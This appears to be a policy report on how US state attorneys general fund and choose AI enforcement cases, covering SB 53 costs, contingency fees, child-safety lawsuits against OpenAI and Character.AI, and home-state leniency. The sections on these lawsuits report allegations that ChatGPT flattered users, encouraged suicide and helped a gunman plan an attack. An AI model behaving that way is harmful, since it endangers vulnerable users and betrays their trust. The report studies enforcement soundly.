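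New York's AG has a smaller office, which has long said it has more than 650 assistant attorneys general and 1,700 employees in all. Cleary Gottlieb's *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations in Response to Perceived Federal Gaps* (2026) reports that both states have increased funding for enforcement, but gives no amounts.

The law firm Fisher Phillips describes New York's fees on AI developers as funding oversight by the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The act sets no fixed amount because the fees depend on what that office costs to run. They will not pay for the attorney general's lawyers, so Attorney General Letitia James would have to fund a lawsuit from her office's ordinary budget or ask the legislature for more money.

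### Suits against the federal government

The California attorney general's office spent about $20.4 million and 92,212 hours of lawyers' and other staff time on disputes with the federal government between July 2024 and June 2025. That is equivalent to 51 people working full time at 1,800 hours a year each. The office projected a cost of $34 million for the following year, which would pay for about 85 people if the cost per hour stayed the same.

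The office had $16.7 million for federal disputes in 2025–26, and the governor proposed to release another $10 million. That would still have left the office more than $7 million short, so it would have had to find the money elsewhere, ask for more or do less of the work.

An AG has good financial reasons to put cases against the federal government first. California's office says its suits have protected access to more than $175 billion in federal money, $168 billion of it in a single case over a funding freeze. The total includes all the money at risk, some of which might have arrived without a lawsuit, but it is still far larger than any plausible penalty under SB 53.

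The federal cases and SB 53 work do not necessarily need the same people, however. The federal cases fall mainly to lawyers who handle constitutional law, immigration, civil rights and health care, while the office planned its SB 53 positions for the Consumer Protection Section. An immigration lawyer would be of limited use in a case about AI testing. Senior managers are more likely to work on both, and an AG can always reassign staff, as California's office did when it stopped checking companies under the supply-chain law. Legislators who funded eight SB 53 positions can at least ask what work those staff have done.

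### Where the penalties go

SB 53's penalty clause does not assign penalties to a specific fund, so under California's general rule they would go to the General Fund, which the legislature can spend on anything. The AG's office would pay for the case and have no special claim on the proceeds.

Penalties under the unfair competition law go into a separate fund that the AG can use for consumer-protection investigations and lawsuits, so a successful case can help pay for later ones. This gives the office a financial reason, as well as legal ones, to prefer the older law.

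The legislature has weakened that incentive by borrowing $130 million from the fund in 2024–25 and $150 million in 2025–26 to support the General Fund. The Senate committee's figures show the balance falling from $216 million to a projected $1.9 million in 2026–27. The state plans to repay the loans around 2027–28, but no law sets a deadline. Until the loans are repaid, the office needs new penalties more but can be less sure of keeping them.

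In 2014, New York Attorney General Eric Schneiderman and Governor Andrew Cuomo, both Democrats, disputed who should control $613 million from a settlement with JPMorgan Chase. The penalty clause in the state's RAISE Act does not reserve penalties for the attorney general's office.

### What a case might cost

California's suit against OpenAI offers a starting point for an estimate. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names eight state lawyers besides Bonta. Suppose a similar team brought a case under SB 53 alone. The estimate below makes these assumptions:

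- The team works on the case for two years, and a full-time lawyer works 1,800 hours a year.
- Each hour costs $220. This was the office's published rate for lawyers until the end of June 2024, according to the California Department of Justice's *Legal Services Revolving Fund (LSRF) Billing Rates Frequently Asked Questions* (2024).
- Experts cost $500,000, which is two years of the consultant budget in the SB 53 request. The last column tests a harder case with $2 million of expert work.
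- The court imposes the maximum penalty of $1 million for every violation.

| Share of the lawyers' time | Hours | Cost of lawyers | Total with $500,000 for experts | Violations needed to cover it | Violations needed if experts cost $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full time | 28,800 | $6.3 million | $6.8 million | 7 | 9 |
| Half time | 14,400 | $3.2 million | $3.7 million | 4 | 6 |
| Quarter time | 7,200 | $1.6 million | $2.1 million | 3 | 4 |

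The $220 hourly rate is the firmest of these assumptions. California Government Code Section 11044 requires the AG to charge state agencies enough to recover the cost of legal work, so the rate should reflect costs without a private firm's profit. The federal disputes cost about $221 an hour. The office has since replaced the $220 rate, but a $10 increase would add only $144,000 to the half-time case.

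The lawyers' time is much less certain. The half-time and quarter-time rows are more realistic than the full-time one, because the senior lawyers on the complaint also supervise other work. But two years may be too short. If the half-time team needed three years, as the office expects for gambling cases, and spent $250,000 a year on experts, the total would be $5.5 million, and it would take penalties for six violations to cover it. The estimate also leaves out support staff, appeals and the cost of storing and searching the company's documents.

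The assumption about penalties is the most generous, because SB 53 ties the amount to the severity of the violation, and a late report might bring far less than $1 million. At $100,000 per violation, the state would need to prove 37 violations to cover the cost of the half-time case. A developer has only a few duties under the law, so an AG would have trouble proving that many unless the court counted each day or each document as a separate violation.

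The September 2025 amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). At the old maximum, the penalty for a single violation would have covered the cost of every case in the table.

New York's higher penalty for later violations also helps cover the cost of a case. If a case there cost as much as the half-time case, penalties of $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for the second would cover it. This assumes a court would count the second violation as a later one even if the AG proved both in the same lawsuit.

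When penalties cover the cost of a case, the state treasury benefits more than the AG's office, which has to work within its budget whatever happens to the penalties. The half-time case would use about 84% of the money requested for SB 53 over two years, leaving little for handling employees' reports or a second investigation. The main drawback for Bonta is losing the other work those lawyers could have done.

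### Why an attorney general might sue at a loss

AGs often sue without expecting to recover their costs, because a court order can be worth more to the public than a penalty. The OpenAI complaint asks for penalties, an injunction and abatement, which is an order to remove the danger. Better containment of OpenAI's test systems would protect people even if the state collected no money. SB 53 doesn't provide for such orders, so an AG suing under that law alone needs other reasons to justify the cost.

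A case against one frontier developer could deter the others, since there are so few that all of them would notice it. A company might fear the penalty less than having its internal emails read out in court, losing customers or facing private lawsuits based on what the attorney general found.

A lawsuit can also produce evidence that an investigation could not. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the AG's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Once a case is in court, a judge can supervise the exchange of documents and punish a party that refuses to cooperate. If an AG regularly gave up when a company resisted, companies would find future subpoenas easier to ignore.

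Losing a case can also weaken deterrence. If the AG spent $4 million on the first case under SB 53 and lost, other developers would learn that the law was hard to enforce. That risk gives a cautious office another reason to start with a paperwork violation.

### How contingency fees work

An AG without enough staff can hire a private law firm on a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever the case recovers. The firm usually pays for lawyers, experts and other expenses as the case proceeds. If the state loses, the firm normally gets no fee, so taxpayers risk little.

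Some AGs advertise for firms and compare their bids. In other cases, a firm develops a legal theory, finds a possible defendant and offers the case to an AG. The contract specifies the firm's percentage, or a formula for calculating it, and who makes the decisions.

The law firm Keller Postman reportedly billed Texas about $97 million, or 7% of the total, for its work on the state's $1.4 billion facial-recognition settlement with Meta. Texas law limits such fees by requiring firms to record their hours and capping the multiplier on their hourly rate at four. Without that limit, a firm taking a 25% share would have received $350 million.

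In a smaller case, Microsoft settled Mississippi's antitrust and consumer claims in 2009 for about $100 million, much of it in vouchers. The state's outside lawyers received $10 million. The state auditor objected that they were paid directly, without the legislature's involvement, and in 2012 the Mississippi Supreme Court agreed that the fees were public money.

### Who has to stay in control

California's courts once came close to banning governments from hiring private lawyers on contingency fees in public nuisance cases. In *People ex rel. Clancy v. Superior Court* (1985), the city of Corona had hired a private lawyer, James Clancy, to close an adult bookstore as a nuisance. Clancy would earn $60 an hour if the city won and $30 if it lost. The California Supreme Court disqualified him, reasoning that a lawyer who brings a nuisance case for the government has to be neutral, much as a prosecutor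 does, and that a lawyer whose pay depends on winning has a personal stake in the result.

The court narrowed that rule in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), after a group of cities and counties hired private firms to sue makers of lead paint. The court allowed the contracts because government lawyers without a financial stake could control the case. Those lawyers must be able to veto any decision by the private firms, and one with supervisory authority must take part personally. Only the government lawyers can decide whether to settle, and the defendant must be able to contact them directly.

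*Santa Clara* might not allow every contingency-fee contract in a frontier AI case. The court stressed that the paint companies had stopped making lead paint long ago, so the suit did not threaten an existing business. The suit in *Clancy* had threatened to close a business and had also raised free-speech concerns. An AI developer could argue that a nuisance suit to halt its model training is closer to *Clancy*, and that private lawyers on a contingency fee should be barred from it. The argument would be weaker if the AG sought only money or a change in testing.

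Contingency-fee contracts seem safer in suits for penalties under the unfair competition law. In *American Bankers Management Company v. Heryford* (2018), a federal appeals court rejected a company's claim that a California district attorney had violated due process by hiring contingency-fee lawyers for such a suit.

California's civil service protections may be another obstacle to hiring outside lawyers. Courts have read the state constitution as limiting the state's power to give private contractors work that state employees normally do. A union of state lawyers relied on this rule to challenge Bonta's hiring of the firm Lieff Cabraser for a climate suit against oil companies, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight. The union could also object to hiring a private firm for an AI case, especially now that the office has asked for permanent staff to enforce SB 53.

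New York's highest court seems not to have issued a ruling equivalent to *Santa Clara*. The main constraints on the AG are lawyers' general ethical duties and the state's contracting rules, under which the comptroller, who is also elected, ordinarily reviews large contracts. The state's best-known experience with these fees came from the tobacco litigation, when arbitrators awarded its outside lawyers $625 million. A trial judge tried to reopen the award, but in 2003 an appeals court held that he had no authority to do so. This suggests that New York has to control fees when it signs the contract, because judges may be unable to reduce them later.

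### Why SB 53 would not attract these firms

A private firm would have little reason to take a case under SB 53 for a share of the penalties. With a 25% share, it would earn at most $250,000 for each violation. If it did the 14,400 hours of work in the half-time example and proved one violation, it would earn about $17 an hour. It would need to prove 13 violations to match the state's rate of $220 an hour. Because it might receive nothing, it would expect to earn well above that rate when it won.

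Broader claims offer much larger recoveries. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may be able to count violations by the number of people a company misled. If a developer's false safety statements reached a million customers, the theoretical maximum would be $2.5 billion. Judges rarely award anything near the maximum, but the possibility gives a company a strong reason to settle. Nuisance cases can also bring in large sums. The lead-paint companies in the *Santa Clara* case settled for $305 million in 2019.

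Contingency fees could therefore push an AG further toward older laws and toward cases with many victims. They could also affect what the AG asks for, because a private firm earns more from a large payment than from a promise of safer testing, even though safer testing may be what the public most needs. *Santa Clara* addresses this conflict by leaving settlement to government lawyers, but an AG may find it hard to reject a large offer after the firm has spent years and millions of dollars on the case.

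### The charge of pay-to-play

Critics say contingency contracts let AGs reward their political supporters. A law firm can donate to an AG's campaign, suggest a lawsuit and then win the contract to run it. In 2014 a *New York Times* investigation by Eric Lipton described plaintiffs' firms courting AGs with donations and ready-made cases. Like donations from companies under investigation, these donations do not prove that the money bought the AGs' decisions.

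In the worst proven abuse, former Texas attorney general Dan Morales pleaded guilty to federal charges in 2003 after trying to obtain hundreds of millions of dollars in tobacco fees for a friend who had done little of the work. Some states now cap fees. Florida allows 25% of the first $10 million recovered and lower percentages above that, usually up to a maximum fee of $50 million. California and New York do not seem to have a similar cap.

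Defenders of contingency fees reply that many states could not otherwise sue a large company. When Mississippi's AG, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco industry in 1994, private firms paid for a case that the state could not have afforded. A ban on contingency fees would have protected the tobacco companies far more than Mississippi's taxpayers. Other states also sued, which led to the national settlement of 1998.

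That reply is persuasive for a small state but less so for California, whose complaint against OpenAI lists only state lawyers. The office can evidently staff at least one major AI case itself. It would have a better argument for outside help if it wanted to pursue several developers at once, or if OpenAI's defense kept most of the office's technology lawyers busy. Even then, it could pay a firm by the hour, which would cost more up front but give the firm no share of the recovery.

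## Child-safety cases against chatbot companies

Attorneys general have mostly used their discretion over AI to act on chatbots that harm children. No frontier safety law prompted them to, and most of the laws they used are older than the chatbots. Their letters, investigations and lawsuits since 2025 are the best available record of which AI cases they choose for themselves.

### From letters to lawsuits

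On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to the leading AI companies about the safety of children who talk to chatbots, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025). Two Republicans and two Democrats led the group. The signatories came from 42 states and two territories, as MLex's *More than 40 US state AGs demand companies end predatory AI interactions* (2025) reports, and the recipients ranged from Google and OpenAI to small makers of companion apps. The letter followed reports that Meta had allowed its AI assistants to have romantic conversations with children.

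In their letter, the AGs said the companies profit from children's use of chatbots and so have "a legal obligation to them as consumers", as quoted in Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*. Most of the later lawsuits rest on this legal theory. If a child using a chatbot is a consumer, every state already has a law that applies. But the letter made no specific demands, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. In December, 42 AGs wrote again and asked for particular safeguards. The Connecticut Attorney General, who signed, said the group had pointed to incidents of self-harm and violence.

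Signing a joint letter takes little staff time and doesn't commit an office to anything, so fewer AGs were ready to sue than these totals suggest. Some had gone further. In December 2024, Ken Paxton of Texas announced an investigation of Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. In August 2025, he opened another into whether Character.AI and Meta had misleadingly presented chatbots as mental-health tools.

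Kentucky's Republican AG, Russell Coleman, filed the first state lawsuit against a chatbot company on 8 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). He accused Character.AI of preying on children and leading them to harm themselves. At least ten more states had sued by mid-November, all of them targeting OpenAI.

| Filed in 2026 | State and AG's party | Defendant | Main claims | Status |
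|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Kentucky (R) | Character.AI | Consumer protection, data privacy | Company filed for bankruptcy in October |
| 1 June | Florida (R) | OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, fraud, public nuisance | In state court; AG asked for a temporary injunction in September |
| 14 October | Arizona (D) | OpenAI | Consumer protection | Filed in state court |
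| 14 October | Arkansas (R) | OpenAI | Consumer protection, children's privacy, negligence, public nuisance, defective design | Filed in state court |
| 14 October | Montana (R) | OpenAI | Consumer protection, data privacy | Filed in state court |
| 14 October | Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia (all R) | OpenAI | Consumer protection | Filed in state court |
| November | Oregon (D) | OpenAI | Child safety | Filed |

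Republicans brought nine of these eleven suits and Democrats brought two. The count is a minimum and excludes cases in which a chatbot is a side issue, such as Utah's 2025 suit against Snap. It also excludes California's November suit against OpenAI, which concerns a security incident.

The eleven lawsuits are better counted as four decisions, because eight states coordinated theirs and filed on the same day. The four are Kentucky's, Florida's, the October group's and Oregon's, which Campbell (2026) reported on 17 November in *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*. Republicans still lead by this count, but four decisions are too few to measure a difference between the parties.

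Even so, the pattern is the reverse of the one in antitrust, where Republican AGs file fewer cases than Democrats. The October group, which included only one Democrat, was also narrower than the group of 42 AGs who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* suggests a possible tactical reason. The October group may have filed separately to put their cases before local juries, since a joint case usually leads to a joint settlement.

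The date of the October suits fits the theory that AGs look for publicity before elections. Brenna Bird of Iowa announced the suits at the state capitol with three other Republican AGs, 20 days before the election (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts*). Six of the eight states were about to elect an AG. The other two, Kentucky and Oregon, don't fit the theory because they had no AG election in 2026. The share is unremarkable, since about 30 of the 43 states that elect an AG did so that year, but the AGs could have filed in September or December. Dove found a similar rise in joint antitrust cases before elections.

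If the suits were meant to help Bird's campaign, they didn't help enough, and her successor will inherit Iowa's case in January.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

*Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Fabbro, 2026) reports that Florida's AG, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI on X on 9 April 2026. Later that month he also opened a criminal investigation, after prosecutors read ChatGPT's conversations with a man accused of shooting people at Florida State University in 2025. Under Florida law, someone who helps or advises a criminal can be as guilty as the criminal. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*).

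Uthmeier filed the civil suit on 1 June, less than eight weeks after announcing the first investigation. The states that investigated Meta in 2021 took almost two years to sue. Uthmeier could move faster because the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies mainly on news articles, academic studies and lawsuits that families had already filed. He also had help from Keller Postman, the outside firm that handled Texas's facial-recognition case against Meta. Three of its lawyers are named on the complaint.

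The state alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as reliable and safe, including for teenagers, even though the chatbot gave false medical advice, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and helped users plan violence. Its main example involving a child is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations in which ChatGPT discussed his plans. The state also alleges that before the shooting at Florida State, in which two people died and six were injured, ChatGPT told the gunman when the student union was busiest.

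Third, the state argues that OpenAI designed the product in ways that made these harms more likely. ChatGPT tends to agree with users, talks like a friend and remembers personal details, which keeps people using it and gives the company more data and subscriptions. Finally, the state argues that OpenAI and Altman knew about the dangers. It says they cut months of safety testing for GPT-4o to one week to launch a day before Google. It also says that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control highly advanced AI, but gave it 1 to 2%.

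These last allegations matter most for frontier safety because they compare a company's safety promises with what it did. An AG would have to do the same in a case under SB 53 over a broken safety framework. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of neglecting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for catastrophic risks.

Other parts of the complaint are weaker. Many of the deaths happened outside Florida, and OpenAI can argue that users' own decisions caused the harm. The claim that ChatGPT damages people's ability to think relies partly on a preprint study of brain activity in only 54 people. Much of the account of Altman's character comes from a magazine article, so the state would need witnesses or internal documents to prove it at trial. In a statement quoted by Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), OpenAI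 agreed that minors need significant protection but said it already had industry-leading protections in place.

#### Old laws for a new product

Four of the ten counts use Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment, so the state doesn't have to find a parent who believed a particular advertisement. A practice can also be unfair without being deceptive, for example if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. The state applies this test to the lack of effective age checks and to features that encourage heavy use.

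The act allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a company acts willfully if it should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The Florida Attorney General alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $100 million, the same as the maximum for 100 violations of SB 53.

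One count relies on a standard from the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires companies to get parents' consent before knowingly collecting data from children under 13. Florida is suing under state law, arguing that a violation of the federal rule is an unfair practice. The case went to federal court, but in September a judge sent it back, ruling that a state claim based on a violation of federal law did not give the federal court jurisdiction, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). The ruling decided only where the case would be heard, but it helps other AGs who want to use federal standards in state court.

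The last count is public nuisance, which Florida defines broadly enough to include harm to public health. The state says ChatGPT endangers the whole community, including people who have never used it, and asks for money and a court order to end the danger. This is the most ambitious part of the case because nuisance law developed to deal with problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers, and judges disagree about whether it covers harm from products. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court ruled that its state's nuisance law did not, and threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), a Florida appeals court upheld the dismissal of Miami-Dade County's suit against gun makers because it saw the suit as an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts. OpenAI can argue that the state is trying to regulate AI in the same way.

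#### What Florida wants a judge to order

In June the state asked for penalties, damages and permanent orders against OpenAI. The orders would stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The state also wants to hold Altman personally liable on nine of the ten counts, all except fraud.

In September Uthmeier went further and sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that he argued OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology.

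Florida has no frontier safety law, yet it has asked for a stronger remedy than the fines SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide. That remedy would be difficult to win, because a judge can more easily connect past injuries to a ban on serving children than to a ban on training a model that nobody has used yet.

### Why children came first

Children's cases have victims an AG can name, and often parents willing to speak. The families' own lawsuits also supply some of the evidence an AG needs. Florida's complaint quotes chat logs from the Raine family's suit and from one filed by the widow of a man killed at Florida State. Nobody has comparable evidence about a catastrophe that a skipped risk assessment might have caused.

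The suits also rely on familiar laws. Arizona's AG, Kris Mayes, the only Democrat in the October group, sued under the state's consumer-protection law alone. Zweifel-Keegan divides her case into five theories, which include false statements about safety, hidden design tricks that make users dependent, and unlicensed medical and legal advice. Consumer-protection lawyers have made similar arguments about other products for decades. Other states added claims under their own laws. Montana used a privacy law that restricts design features meant to keep minors online, and Iowa used a law that increases penalties for harm to older people.

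Child safety is also an unusually safe political issue for AGs. In November 2025, 36 AGs from both parties asked Congress not to block state AI laws and gave the risks to children as a leading reason, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The signatories included the Republican AGs of Idaho and Kansas, who later sued OpenAI. A Republican AG who enforced a frontier safety law might seem to be defying President Trump, whose December 2025 executive order opposed state AI laws but told officials drafting a federal replacement to leave child-safety laws alone. That exception may help explain why Republicans have led the cases against chatbot companies.

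Opinion polls suggest that voters care about catastrophic risk from AI as well as children's safety. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, or develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. 80% chose keeping the rules and 9% chose faster development. That fall, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 adults about superhuman AI. 64% said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

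The wording of both questions probably raised support for caution, since few people choose fewer safety rules or something unproven when offered the alternative. Neither question mentioned children or chatbots, so the polls can't show which issue would win an AG more votes. A better poll would ask people to choose between a case over a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide and a case over a company that ignored its own catastrophic-risk plan.

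Voters have more direct experience of chatbots. Florida's complaint cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers said they had used AI for companionship at least once. Parents can easily imagine their own child among them, and that may matter more to an AG than poll numbers on fear of superhuman AI.

### Competition for staff or practice for later cases

Child-safety work could slow enforcement of frontier AI laws by occupying the same lawyers. The California attorney general's office planned its SB 53 positions for the Consumer Protection Section, whose usual work is close to a chatbot case. The office took Meta to trial in 2026 over harm to children and has a similar suit against TikTok. In September 2025, Attorney General Bonta supported a bill to restrict companion chatbots for children, which Governor Newsom vetoed. That month, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general also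 wrote to OpenAI about safety. If experienced technology lawyers spend years on such matters, the office could take longer to follow up on an SB 53 tip.

The opposite argument is that child-safety cases prepare an office to handle frontier AI cases. Staff learn how AI companies test models, which records they keep and which experts can explain them to a jury. Florida's criminal subpoena demanded OpenAI's policies and internal training material covering more than two years, according to the Florida Attorney General. Another attorney general could adapt such a request to check whether a company had followed its safety framework.

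The October suits support this second argument because they combine the two subjects. Arizona's fifth theory is that OpenAI deceived consumers by failing to secure the isolated environments where it tests its models and by hiding the hacking that followed. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) quotes Idaho's warning of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Some of the states want judges to halt advanced testing until safeguards are in place. A year earlier, the AGs' joint letters had focused on what chatbots say to users.

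But an office can easily add a claim to a complaint without much expertise. Zweifel-Keegan describes the evidence behind the October suits as a limited, shared set of chat logs and whistleblower accounts. The states may also have added the hacking incidents because those were in the news. So far, the suits are stronger evidence that AGs have found a legal theory for frontier risks than that they can prove a case under it.

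A settlement could also undo some of the benefit. OpenAI might agree to strict age checks and a large payment, and in return the states might drop their frontier safety claims without getting any change in model testing. The deal would be popular because parents would notice the age checks, but the states would have used the frontier safety claims mainly as bargaining power.

Most of the eleven states have no law like SB 53, so child-safety cases there can't be displacing enforcement of one. Displacement matters most as a concern in California and New York, and neither has filed any of the suits in the table. Chatbot lawsuits are therefore unlikely to explain the lack of cases under SB 53, although letters, investigations and the Meta trial still used staff time.

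Time records would be the best way to tell whether child-safety cases are crowding out frontier AI work or building the office's ability to do it, though both could be true in different years. Crowding out would mean that lawyers assigned to SB 53 had spent most of their hours on children's cases and left credible tips waiting. If the same lawyers had moved from children's cases to frontier cases and reused subpoenas and experts, the child-safety work would be building that ability.

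Outsiders can't see those records, but they can compare the names of the lawyers on the complaints. If some of the same California lawyers worked on the Meta and OpenAI cases, that would suggest that experience carries over, and also that both kinds of case depend on the same few people. If AGs insisted on outside checks of model testing in a settlement with OpenAI, even after winning protections for children, that would show that the frontier claims were more than bargaining power.

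### Inquiries that never become lawsuits

Counting lawsuits can miss state investigations, as Character.AI's bankruptcy showed. On 14 October 2026, 40 attorneys general from both parties asked the bankruptcy court to protect users' conversations in any sale of the company. The Illinois Attorney General's office disclosed in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that several states, including Illinois, had begun investigating after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's death and had found possible violations of consumer-protection and privacy law.

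The table lists one Character.AI case, brought by a Republican. But several states took part in the investigation, including Illinois, which has a Democratic AG. The nine-to-two count exaggerates the difference between the parties if Democrats tend to investigate together and sue only when talks fail, while Republicans such as Uthmeier announce their inquiries on social media.

Attorneys general (AGs) can also get results by pressing companies privately, without suing. By February 2026 both Meta and Character.AI had barred minors from their AI chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Private lawsuits, bad publicity and the AGs' inquiries all came before those changes, so nobody can tell how much the AGs contributed. A court order would also have been harder to undo than Character.AI's restrictions, which the Illinois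 Attorney General warned were voluntary and incomplete and could be reversed by a buyer.

Publicly traded companies have to tell investors about investigations that could seriously affect the business, so filings by Meta or Google may reveal an inquiry that no AG has announced. Privately owned AI developers have no such duty.

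## Whether attorneys general spare companies based in their own state

Several companies covered by SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have their headquarters in California. In a case against any of them, Bonta would be acting against an employer and taxpayer in his own state, and possibly a donor. The statistical studies give some reason to expect leniency, since states with more large employers filed fewer antitrust cases, though the evidence on donors is weak. The records of individual companies are more direct evidence, because they show what the home state did while other states took action over the same conduct.

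### Why a home state might hold back, or go first

An AG who sues a local company puts some local jobs and tax revenue at risk. If the company shrinks or moves away, the AG's voters bear the losses, while people everywhere share the benefits of safer AI. A large employer also has allies in the legislature, which sets the AG's budget. An AG in a distant state has less reason to worry about these consequences.

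But a local company is also the most visible target, because local reporters cover it and voters know its name. The AG can subpoena former employees who live nearby, and other witnesses in the state, without asking another state's courts for help. The company also can't plausibly argue that its home state's courts lack jurisdiction over it. Its location can give the AG powers that most other AGs lack, as happened when OpenAI wanted to restructure.

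An AI developer's threat to leave the state is also weaker than it sounds. Moving its headquarters would disrupt its research staff, and SB 53 would still apply because its definition of a frontier developer doesn't depend on where a company is based.

### The record in California, Washington and Texas

| Home state and company | Matter | What others did | What the home state's AG did |
|---|---|---|---|
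| California, Meta | Harm to children, 2021–26 | Seven other states helped lead | Led |
| California, Meta | Antitrust suit, December 2020 | New York led a large coalition | Joined at the start |
| California, Google | Antitrust investigation, 2019 | 48 states took part | Stayed out |
| California, Google | Search monopoly suit, October 2020 | 11 states sued with the US Justice Department | Joined in December 2020 |
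| California, Google | Advertising monopoly | Texas led a suit in December 2020 | Joined a federal suit when it began in January 2023 |
| California, Google | Location tracking | 40 states settled in November 2022 | Settled alone in September 2023 |
| California, Uber | Drivers' employment status | Massachusetts sued in July 2020 | Sued in May 2020 |
| Washington, Microsoft | Antitrust suit, 1998 | 20 states sued | Stayed out |
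| Washington, Amazon | Antitrust suit, September 2023 | 17 states sued with the Federal Trade Commission | Stayed out |
| Texas, Tesla | Claims about self-driving | California's motor vehicle agency brought a case in 2022 | No known suit |
| Texas, X and xAI | Sexualized images made with Grok, January 2026 | California and Arizona opened investigations | No known suit |

California's record with Google looks most like reluctance to pursue a home-state company. In 2019, California and Alabama were the only states that did not join the Texas-led antitrust investigation. Xavier Becerra, then California's AG, gave no conclusive public explanation. But in December 2020 he became the first Democratic AG to join the federal search case against Google. The 11 states that originally joined that case all had Republican AGs, so party is another possible reason for the delay.

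States that acted later did not always get weaker settlements. Forty states shared $391.5 million from Google over its tracking of users' locations. California negotiated separately and settled ten months later for $93 million. That was nearly a quarter of the forty states' combined total, though California has less than an eighth of the country's population.

California acted early against Meta and Uber. KQED's *AG Rob Bonta Breaks Down California's Legal Fights with Trump* credits Bonta's office with leading the $17 billion settlement with Meta. The Uber case is a better test of whether a threat to leave works. Becerra and three city attorneys sued Uber and Lyft for treating their drivers as contractors, and when a judge ruled against the companies in August 2020, both threatened to suspend service in the state. Becerra continued the case. The companies and other app-based businesses then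 spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure that let them keep classifying drivers as contractors, and voters passed it that November. A rich local company may therefore be able to change the law even if it can't persuade the AG.

Washington fits the reluctance theory better. The 2023 federal case against Amazon is in a court in Seattle, where the company is based, yet Washington is not a plaintiff. California had sued Amazon by itself a year earlier. In January 2022, Washington's AG, Bob Ferguson, did make Amazon pay $2.25 million and end a program under which, he alleged, it fixed prices with outside sellers. After that settlement, his office may have seen less need for another antitrust case, but $2.25 million is a tiny sum for Amazon, and the 2023 suit attacked far more of its business.

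Local companies can also be useful allies. When Ferguson challenged President Trump's travel ban in 2017, Amazon and Expedia supplied statements about the harm to their employees and businesses. An AG who often sues the federal government may want to stay on good terms with companies that can provide such evidence.

Texas is the hardest state to interpret, because Elon Musk's companies are partly based there and are also politically close to its Republican leaders. In November 2023 Ken Paxton opened an investigation of Media Matters, a liberal group whose report had driven advertisers away from X. X sued the group the same day. X was still based in San Francisco and didn't announce its move to Texas until the following July, so Paxton can't have been helping it out of loyalty to a local employer. His apparent inaction since then may owe as much to politics as to geography.

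Paxton has also acted against a Texas AI company, Pieces Technologies of Dallas, which sold hospitals AI summaries of patients' records. In September 2024 he settled with Pieces over its claims about the summaries' accuracy. The company was small, and the settlement included no fine. If Texas companies do have a home-state advantage, it seems to be limited to those with political influence.

xAI complicates the comparison further. When Bonta opened his investigation into Grok's images, the company had its headquarters in Palo Alto, so he was investigating a frontier developer in his own state. xAI became part of SpaceX, a Texas company, the next month.

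### OpenAI asks to restructure

The longest dealings between a frontier developer and its home-state AG began before SB 53 existed. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control, and in 2024 it planned to free the business from that control. Charities can't make such a change freely, because California's AG supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, and Delaware's AG represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

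Delaware's Democratic AG, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. Bonta's investigation had begun earlier that year.

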